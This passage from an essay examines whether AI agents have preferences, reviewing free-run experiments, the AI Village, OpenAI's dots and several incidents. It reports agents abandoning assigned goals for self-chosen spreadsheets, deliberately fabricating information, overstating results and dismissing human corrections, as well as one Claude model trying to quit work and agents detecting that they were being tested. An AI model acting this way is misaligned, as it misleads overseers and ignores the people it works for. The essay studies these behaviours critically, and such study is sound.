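These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 5 would reach 88 per cent after two independent passes, while someone who began at 1 to 500 would reach only 7 per cent. But experimenters could estimate the strength of the tests by applying them to programs known to have no preference, such as a script that always returns to the last folder it opened. They could also train a model to like some obscure game and count how often it passes. *The Innate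 Economic Preferences of Language Models* did something similar with risk, adjusting a model's weights until its choices closely matched a chosen tolerance for risk.

### Feeling and origin

Even if an agent very probably has a stable preference for chess, we still wouldn't know whether it feels anything. An agent that gets restless without chess would give up the same number of conversions for a game as one that only ranks chess highly. We have the same problem with the bumblebees, although they at least have nervous systems somewhat like ours.

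The tests also cannot show where a preference ultimately came from. Training records might, if the developers kept them, but Frankfurt and Mele would still disagree about whether that history matters.

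## What current AI agents do when told to do as they like

In a free-run experiment, researchers leave an agent running without an assigned task and record what it does. This is case D, where an agent may do as it likes, and the same rival explanations apply: the prompt, imitation, the scaffold and chance. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 offered agents very different things to do.

### Ten cycles with a notebook

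In Szeider's experiment, the agents had only a database for notes and an operator they could message. He ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs into three groups.

In seven runs, the agent took on a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies. It designed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with "negative pheromones", worked out when the algorithm would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the steps in writing and found four bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its notes instead, and called this a "fascinating result". In the other seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. One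 running Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. Szeider describes no agent that played a game.

Chance probably doesn't explain how the runs fell into groups. GPT-5 and o3 each took up projects in all three of their runs, and Opus 4.1 took up philosophy in all three. If the 18 results were shuffled at random among the models, three or more models would get three matching runs only about 1 per cent of the time. The low sampling temperatures made repetition more likely, but they can't be the whole reason, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and its three runs fell into three different groups.

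The prompt probably explains why so many agents wrote about themselves. It called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and then described its cycles, memories and operator. With an empty database, an agent had little to read about except itself. The operator's replies also influenced the agents. The Gemini agent asked what its purpose was and got an answer, and after the operator mentioned being mortal, the Opus agent decided that endings give an exchange its meaning. But every model received the same prompt, so it does not explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus 4.1 philosophized. That difference more likely comes from training.

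Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns, and one of his follow-up tests supports this. He had each model continue from the record of a finished run as if it were the model's own past, and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's). Grok 4's average rating was 1 when it continued from its own record and 9.3 when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4's. Its description of itself depended heavily on whose record it had read, so an agent that inherited a chess lover's notes might also describe itself as a chess lover.

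### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave their Eko agents more to do. In the main experiment, thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on the simulated island. It had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agents saw the island only as text listing the position, size and colour of everything. There was no score. Every hour the software put the objects back where they had started.

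One agent spelled out its name in cubes in its fourth hour. In its fifth, it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial. The hourly reset restored the ring, and the agent later used it as a basketball hoop, went bowling with the rock, and laid out constellations on the ground. Another agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood where the hour hand would point. Some agents also did nothing for a while. After finishing a spiral galaxy, the first agent wrote that it was resting at the galaxy's edge, and it answered the automatic requests to continue with single dots.

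Cloos and colleagues found four signs of play in these records: rules the agents invented, activities they repeated in a changed form, make-believe, and goals they pursued for their own sake without strong attachment. The second sign is also one of Burghardt's criteria for play in animals.

Inventing rules comes closest to what Suits meant by playing a game. One agent set eight cubes around a monument and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. It could have walked, but it seems to have given up the easier way just for the challenge. Unlike Smith in Suits's dialogue, it was following a rule it had made itself.

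Another agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 rounds without a drop. The agent noticed that the 50 rounds had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to go up and come down. After the first catches, the program had mostly been grabbing each block again just after letting go of it. The agent threw out its 50-round record and tried again under stricter rules. It had already built a monument to an earlier run of ten rounds, which it now suspected had the same fault.

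A player who kept such a record would be a cheat in Suits's sense, and this agent refused to keep it although no one had asked for a record. But the agent could have refused without any interest in juggling. Developers want a coding assistant to check whether a test has really passed, and that habit could lead an agent to reject a false result.

Cloos and colleagues also compared three Claude models. They removed the models' names from the transcripts and had a fourth, Claude Opus 5, score each episode for the four signs. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 collected about five times as many points as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on every sign. But these totals add up the scores from all of an agent's episodes. A model that is better at building and climbing will complete more episodes, so it can score higher without being more inclined to play.

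### What the agents had learned

A language model can write a convincing account of bowling without having bowled, but the island's software recorded every movement, so there is no doubt that these agents acted. Cloos and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned from what they did. They gave four tasks, with an hour for each, to the thirteen experienced agents and to thirteen newcomers with empty memory files.

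| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from below | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

Both groups had the same weights, so the difference came from the files. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this, because a coding assistant had added the effect when it wrote the island's program. When the researchers erased the trick from one agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

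The agents could not have copied facts about the island from their training text, since the island was new. They also had no reason to expect a test, so they were not practising for one. They may still have been behaving as they thought a curious person would, because someone who only pretends to be interested in a new place also learns where things are.

### The persona and the continue message

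Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents played because their persona file described a curious and easily bored character, which is the simplest explanation. They ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file and cut the system prompt down to a few words about the workspace and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The persona was not enough to produce the play either. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the persona file and the full prompt but took up far fewer activities than the Opus 4.7 agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. The play therefore probably depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 4.7. The software may matter too, because each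 model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's standard instructions.

Some hints remained even in the runs without the persona. The agents still had two memory files, with instructions to record what they had done and learned, which may have made them more likely to do something worth recording. Whenever an agent stopped, it also received the message asking it to continue. Since there were no runs without this message, nobody knows how many agents would have quit after an hour, though the single dots suggest that some might have.

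Cloos and colleagues argue that memorized examples alone cannot explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents learned from it. This is convincing for the particular movements, but bowling, basketball and constellations all come from human culture, and an agent can apply an old idea in a new place. Removing the persona partly tested whether the agents were imitating, and the activities continued. The test was only partial because a model without a persona may still be playing the helpful assistant that its developers trained. A stronger test would give some agents a different character, like the accountant or the ship's cook in the chess protocol, and check whether they still bowled.

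An agent might also play because it thinks somebody wants to watch it play. In early runs, before the researchers blocked access to other files, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

Repeated behaviour can easily be mistaken for a preference, as agent 12 shows. It drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. At the start of a session it checked its list of earlier figures and chose one that was missing. It had also written in its notes, as a verified fact, that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres and was "useless for climbing real obstacles", and that it shouldn't waste time on climbing. This was false. Other agents repeatedly jumped onto the platforms, but agent 12 never set foot on one. It may have drawn because it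 liked drawing, or because it believed that a large part of the island was out of reach.

Erasing the false note and leaving agent 12 alone for another thirty hours would help decide between these explanations. Cloos and colleagues made similar edits to three other agents, but tested those agents only on set tasks, not when left to do as they liked.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village could play chess by opening a website, whereas an agent on the island would have had to build a chess set out of cubes. The Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains that each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a place in a shared group chat, and that the organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks. The project began with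 four agents running for two hours a day and, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, has grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

The organisers occasionally let the agents choose what to do. AI Digest lists six such periods between May and October 2025. Two later ones appear in its *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026).

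| Free period | Running time | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8 hours | Hunting for odd Wikipedia articles, writing a story together |
| June 2025 | 13 hours | Repairing a web browser, setting up a rotating leadership |
| July 2025 | 4 hours | Fixing online shops, a role-playing game |
| Mid-August 2025 | 9 hours | Planning a collection of environmental data |
| Late August 2025 | 15 hours | The number puzzle 2048, Sudoku, a newsletter, bug reports |
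| October 2025 | 15 hours | Computer-generated art, a news digest, a program to fetch NASA pictures |
| December 2025 | 20 hours | Letters about AI consciousness, dashboards, clearing inboxes |
| February 2026 | 16 hours | An archive of the Village's history, essays, dashboards |

Chess does not appear in any of these summaries. Most of the activities look like office work or creative writing, and the only game the agents started in May, the Wikipedia hunt, lasted about twelve minutes.

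The agents were less free than the names of these weeks suggest. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October the organisers ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports because the agents had been producing so many of them. In December they asked each agent to pick "something entirely new" and suggested clearing its inbox as a side project, which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 then did. In February they urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". The agents were therefore under pressure to start something new, even if they would have preferred to do nothing or continue an earlier project. The organisers' December message also called choosing a goal the agents' "new goal for this week", so an agent that chose one may only have been complying.

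Other games appeared in two of the eight periods, and both times the idea can be traced to people. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a human viewer suggested a role-playing game and o3 volunteered to run it. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes Claude Opus 4 playing 2048 and Opus 4.1 working through Sudoku puzzles in late August. The week before, the organisers had asked the agents to complete as many games as they could.

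The August case looks a little like Deci's puzzle experiment, because two agents went on playing after the request to play had ended. But their notes from the week before would have been about games. In the same free week, o3 spent days continuing an earlier search for a spreadsheet that, according to the organisers, had never existed. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, partly attributes the search to old reminders that o3 had never removed from its memory. Opus 4 may have kept returning to 2048 for a similar reason. To tell whether it liked the game, someone would have had to clear its notes and see whether it went back.

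### A tournament by order

The free week of 8 to 12 December 2025 is especially useful because a chess tournament followed it. The agents could have played chess that week, but the summary mentions none that did. Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded with people about consciousness, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard. The following week, the organisers told them all to hold an online chess tournament, and the agents signed up at Lichess, a free chess website.

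Opus 4.5 welcomed the tournament as "a great strategic challenge", according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, but then failed to make a move on the website for 28 sessions in a row. Like other agents, it did much better once it began sending its moves as text commands, as a human had suggested, and it finished with 91 moves. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could not see a screen, wrote a program that checked every 30 seconds whether it was DeepSeek's turn, and the program won games by itself. GPT-5 spent the week trying to log in and never played.

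The agents decided how to play, sometimes inventively, but they played because they were told to. Opus 4.5's enthusiasm is also a reason to be cautious about what agents say they enjoy, because it praised a chess tournament that somebody else had chosen, days after spending a free week on something else.

In other weeks, the organisers asked for games without saying which. The opening message of the August 2025 games week, in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), recommended turn-based games because the agents were too slow for anything else. Chess fits that advice, and at least three of the seven agents tried it. Binksmith reports that Grok 4 played against a very weak computer opponent but didn't finish a game, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess and soon moved on. Opus 4 waited more than four minutes for its opponent's first move. Both Claude models then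 spent most of their time on 2048. This is weak evidence of whether they liked chess, since an agent has good reason to leave a game if its opponent never moves.

By June 2026 the agents were much better players. That month the organisers asked each agent to find the hardest game it could win, and banned programs that work out the moves. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the chess engine Stockfish at its fourth difficulty level. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 started with chess and then switched to simpler text games. Opus 4.8 chose chess over many other games, but only as a way to carry out an order to play something difficult.

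### The closest thing to unasked chess

One project in the Village comes closer to an AI deciding on its own to play chess. In the week of 29 June 2026, some of the agents pursued individual goals. AI Digest's list of the websites they built that week includes one documenting GPT-5's "engine-free, publicly auditable Lichess mission". The agents had no chess assignment at the time, and GPT-5 had failed to log in to Lichess in December.

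It is still a weak case. The summary of the week does not describe any games from this mission, so GPT-5 may have written plans and rules without playing. The assigned games week had ended only three days earlier, and its ban on solvers would explain why the mission was "engine-free". Other agents continued games from that week. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the text adventure *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with a perfect score, and GPT-5.4 tried dozens of times to escape from the dungeon game *Hack*. GPT-5 was probably continuing an assignment too, and its notes could show whether it was. The case would be more interesting if the mission first appears in them after GPT-5 was free to choose, rather than during the games week, when the organisers' request would explain it.

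Apart from this project, these records show no sign of an agent taking up chess unasked. But the summaries are an incomplete record. Claude models write them, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. Each summary condenses up to 20 hours of work by several agents into a page or two, so it could easily omit a short game.

The summaries can also rely too much on what agents report. The summary of the August 2025 games week credits Opus 4.1 with completing a game of Mahjong Solitaire. Binksmith found that Opus 4.1 had not matched any pairs of tiles, and that none of the seven agents had won anything that week. A report that an agent had played chess for pleasure would therefore need checking against the record of its actions.

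Even with perfect summaries, the eight free periods in the table contain only about 50 choices, counting each agent once per period. If every agent had a one in ten chance of taking up chess in each period, and the choices were independent, the probability of seeing no chess would be about half of one per cent. If the chance were one in fifty, the probability would be about 36 per cent. So the records are evidence against the idea that agents with free time often turn to chess, but they are compatible with an agent doing so now and then. The choices were not really independent, though, because the same models came back each week and could read one another's messages.

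### The same models in different surroundings

Five of the models Szeider tested were also in the Village, which allows a rough test of whether they behave the same way in a different set-up. Two of them, GPT-5 and o3, behaved much the same in both. They always turned to projects in his experiment, and they spent the Village's free week in October archiving research papers and writing the NASA program.

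Opus 4.1 behaved differently in two set-ups. In all three of Szeider's runs, where it had only a notebook and a prompt about its own existence, it philosophized about its own nature. Szeider took this consistency as a sign that the tendency was deeply embedded in the model. In the AI Village, where it had a web browser, it spent much of a free week on Sudoku and on testing Sudoku websites, according to AI Digest. In October it compared online courses and made a timeline of the history of AI. The consistency Szeider saw may therefore depend on the set-up that his three runs shared.

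Opus 4.7 went from building and drawing on the island to writing in the Village. AI Digest reports that on 3 July 2026 it wrote a thousand short essays in one working day, about 300,000 words in all. On the island, agent 12 also worked through one small variation after another. If anything carries over between the two places, it may be a habit of producing variations, which could apply to almost any activity, including chess openings.

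Whether an agent plays at all seems to depend most on its surroundings. In the Village, where there were inboxes to clear, programs to repair and people who might read the results, the agents mostly worked unless someone had recently got them playing games. On the island, where nothing was useful to anybody, agents running Opus 4.7 built, drew and bowled. These agents may prefer useful work and play only when there is none, or they may take up whatever their surroundings suggest.

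An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by adding an inbox to the island and hiding it on top of the Spire. If the agents prefer useful work, they should find the inbox and answer the mail, but if they only follow suggestions, they should keep stacking the cubes in front of them.

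## What current AI agents do without being asked

The agents on the island and in the AI Village's free weeks had been told to do as they liked, so they may only have been following that instruction. Following instructions cannot explain why an agent does something nobody requested or allowed.

Loukides was looking for evidence of this kind in 2022. He wrote that language models had held many interesting conversations with people, but that the computer had not started any of them or shown that it wanted to have one. He thought Searle's Chinese Room lacked the same thing, since neither the man in the room nor a computer following his rules could decide to have a conversation in Chinese. He would have been equally persuaded by a machine that could produce correct Chinese but refused when asked.

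### Agents that speak first

Computers now start conversations every day. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) covered the launch of Pulse, a ChatGPT feature for people who don't think to ask for help or don't know how. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced "always-on agents" that can work on their own. Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps. When its user is busy, a dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) gives the example of a dot that spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

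A language model does nothing between prompts, so other software has to prompt it. That software may use a timer, for example to have the model look through the user's inbox at seven each morning. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots run scheduled checks like this between conversations.

An event can also trigger a model run. When a message arrives in a workplace chat such as Slack, the chat software notifies the scaffold, which passes the message to the model as part of a prompt. Reynar quotes OpenAI as saying that its own dots start investigating as soon as a bug appears in Slack. ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, offers similar options. Its tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor something for changes.

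After a trigger starts the model, what it does depends largely on standing instructions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user gives the dot a goal and chooses what it can do on its own. The dot also starts with what ChatGPT remembers about that user, and this memory and the goal strongly influence what it does.

Dots can speak first, which is enough if that is all Loukides wanted from a computer. But starting an action is different from selecting an activity. The program in case C starts chess games at unpredictable times, yet it has never selected chess over anything else. A dot does select, since it has to decide whether to attend to the bill or the invoice. However, its choices are mostly about how to help, and somebody else decided that it should help.

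Suppose one of OpenAI's dots notices that its user has one day left to move in an online chess game and offers to open the board. The dot has brought up chess unasked, but only because the user wants to play. A dot that wanted to play would start its own game in a quiet hour, but it would have little opportunity. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes background research with read-only tools, which would let a dot look at a position but not move a piece. It also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. The absence of chess games in dots' quiet hours is therefore poor evidence about what they would choose.

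A more informative test would keep the timer and remove the goals. An experimenter could wake a dot every morning with an empty inbox, no projects and no instruction to be helpful. If it went back to sleep each time, its earlier initiative had probably come from its standing instructions.

### Homework and the flute

The other way to pass Loukides's test is to refuse, and he knew that a refusal can be hard to recognize. In one of his examples, a child hasn't done her homework because the teacher hasn't posted the assignment. In another, a child hasn't done it because she has a concert tomorrow and practising the flute is more important. Both children understand the request, but only the second has compared two activities and chosen one.

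An agent that leaves its assigned work might have a competing preference, like the flute player, or it might have made an error or lost track of the task. The apparent departure could also be a step towards the assigned goal, or the agent could be imitating what people do at work. The outcome alone rarely shows which explanation is correct.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent in the AI Village, became convinced that it was trapped and published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". AI Digest found that the agent was misclicking, though anyone who read only the appeal might have thought it was rebelling against its work.

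### Photographs of Yellowstone

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. While the company was recording demonstrations, Claude stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic described this as an amusing mishap, along with another in which Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage.

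An error is the most likely explanation for the incident, although it resembles case E, in which an agent leaves other work to play. Claude had a job with no obvious connection to national parks. But agents were still bad at using a mouse and screen well into 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. A misplaced click could have opened a page of park photographs, and a model that works from what its screenshots show might have kept scrolling.

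Claude may also have been imitating people, who sometimes look at pictures of mountains when they are tired of coding. It is less likely that the photographs were a step towards the task, unless the program Claude was writing needed a picture. A preference for landscapes would explain the incident, but so would many other things, and the single case Anthropic described isn't enough to tell them apart.

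The screenshots and commands from just before the first photograph would help show why Claude opened it. If Claude had aimed at a button and hit a link beside it, the break was an accident. If it had typed "Yellowstone" into a search box, that would rule out a misclick but not imitation. Anthropic could also have restarted the demonstration many times from the same point. If Claude often went to look at scenery, even when the pictures were several clicks away, that would be much stronger evidence of a preference.

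### o3 and its spreadsheets

In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned the goals the organisers had set to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5 did the same. AI Digest calls both models notorious for doing this "for weeks on end". It concludes that some agents developed tendencies that overrode explicit instructions, and that AI companies clearly do not intend such quirks.

The agents' work on spreadsheets went on for weeks, too long to be explained by a stray click. They also made spreadsheets when no assigned goal called for them, so often that the organisers excluded spreadsheets from the free week of October 2025. An agent with a competing preference would behave much like this.

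But a spreadsheet is also a plausible step towards nearly any goal. Asterisk describes what happened when the organisers let the agents ask humans to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to think of uses for this. Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt, and the agents then added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a story told across continents. o3 immediately began a flowchart, with plans for a dashboard, three datasets and automatically generated location codes. All this took five minutes. A scavenger hunt needs locations and somebody has to keep a list of them, so each addition made some sense given the one before, and o3 may never have thought that it was leaving the goal.

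Lost context could then have led the agents to keep updating the spreadsheets. After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the reasons for them. If o3's notes kept "update the tracker" but dropped what the tracker was for, o3 would have started its next session with a chore and no record of its purpose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt at the start of each session also states the current goal. GPT-5 had its own memory file, so the shared habit may come from how OpenAI trained both models, or one may have picked it up from the other in the group chat.

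The models' training data also includes a lot of text about office work, where people often update spreadsheets when they are unsure what to do next. An agent that imitates a diligent employee could therefore create trackers for everything without being interested in what they track.

AI Digest points out that each model has only one instance in the Village, so its behaviour could depend on the model or on that instance's history. Running ten new copies of o3, with empty memories and separate chats, would help to separate the two. If most of them drifted into making spreadsheets, the experimenter could then give each copy a finished spreadsheet that met all the project's needs. An agent that had been making one only to serve the project should then move on. If it started another instead, it would be showing either a preference or a habit, and adding a penalty for the extra spreadsheet would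 help to distinguish these.

The agents' reasoning might contain the equivalent of the flute player's excuse. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for intentional deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. A similar search could look for o3 acknowledging that the spreadsheet did not serve the goal and deciding to work on it anyway. Finding nothing would be less informative than finding such a case, because the agents also made self-serving false claims without expressing any intention to deceive.

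### Quitting the radio station

Claude came closer to refusing outright in an experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which four AI models each ran a radio station. They dealt with listeners, tracked finances, searched the web and tried to make money. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) reports that they started with the same instructions and developed very different personalities. Gemini kept combining tragedies and pop songs, while Claude tried to quit over concerns about burnout.

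The shared instructions alone cannot explain why Claude behaved differently from the other models. Because each model had only one station, the difference could have come from Claude's training or from something that happened on its station.

The most obvious explanation is imitation, because human workers complain about burnout. Claude's weights don't wear out from use, but in human writing a presenter who has been on the air for days without a break ought to stop, and a language model playing that presenter might say so. Claude's situation could also have made quitting more likely. The island agents did less after several hours in one session, so a long run can change an agent's behaviour even if nothing in it gets tired. Claude may also have quit for business reasons, if the station was losing money and Claude saw no way to turn a profit.

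Asterisk reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped work early in the AI Village. Its sessions were short and full of technical faults. It kept promising to make progress this time, then quit 80 minutes before the end, and only repeated automatic reminders got it working again. Asterisk interprets the quitting as a way of avoiding failure. Agents in the Village also tended to stop after another agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day. In both cases, the agents may have stopped for reasons other than disliking the work.

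A complete log of Claude's broadcasts could show where the idea of burnout came from. A listener might have asked whether Claude ever got tired, or Claude might have found an article about overworked presenters. Andon Labs could also rerun the station with shorter hours, or describe it as an automated music service with no presenter. If Claude quit only as a presenter on a long shift, it was probably acting the part. If it quit under every description, even when the station was profitable, an aversion to the job would be more likely.

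Even then, Claude would only have shown what it did not want to do. Loukides treats the desire not to do something as a sign of will, and perhaps it is, but a person can resign from a radio station without wanting to do anything else in particular. An agent that decides to play chess has to leave its work in order to play.

### Why later models stray less

The newer models in the Village stayed on task better. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals and inventing resources, such as a phone or a budget. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without the distress that Gemini 2.5 Pro had expressed. The organisers had changed the agents' guidance and environment along the way, so the models worked under different conditions.

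Much of the earlier straying was probably error, because it declined as the models became more reliable in general. A real preference for spreadsheets would have no obvious reason to fade when a model got better at keeping track of facts. Some of the straying remains, though. Asterisk found that when the agents were raising money for Doctors Without Borders, they put more effort into showing that the campaign was trustworthy than into reaching possible donors. Rules limiting whom they could contact explain part of this, but the agents still treated this verification as more urgent than it was.

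Better training could also have made the models less willing to act on a competing preference while they have work to do. Someone who stops playing chess at work may have lost interest in the game, or she may be saving it for her free time. To tell which is true of an agent, researchers also need to observe its free time. If it never played chess during assigned weeks but returned to it in every free week, its obedience at work would not be evidence against the preference.

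Loukides's emphasis on disobedience is misleading for the same reason, since an agent that obeys at work can still choose chess in its free time. Apparent disobedience can also come from a mistake. Agents in the Village once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. One agent later described this in a history of the Village as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

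### A safe place to improvise

An agent that follows its own interests could be a nuisance or a danger to the people who rely on it. Cloos and colleagues, whose island agents played without being asked, warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight. They compare an agent to a child, who should be able to explore when the setting is appropriate and follow instructions strictly when it is not. A car on the road or a robot in a factory, they write, "is no place to improvise". Training an agent only to play could upset the balance between exploring and following instructions.

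They propose playgrounds built for safe exploration, with extra monitoring and containment. Their island, for example, has no internet connection, runs each agent in isolation, and records everything the agents do. They also suggest that play could come before work in an agent's development, as it does in a person's.

This works only if the agent knows which setting it is in. That may be difficult, because by late 2025 agents in the Village increasingly assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation" although its computer was connected to the real internet. An agent that had learned to improvise in simulations could improvise in the real world if it made the same mistake. Containment therefore can't depend on the agent's judgment of where it is.

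A playground would also be a good place to study unrequested activity. The software behind the island can save the state of the world and the agent and resume from there. Researchers could give an agent a tedious building task, leave the ring and the rock within reach, and see whether it stopped building to bowl. If it did, they could return to the moment before and run it again, changing one thing at a time, which nobody can do with the afternoon when Claude looked at Yellowstone.
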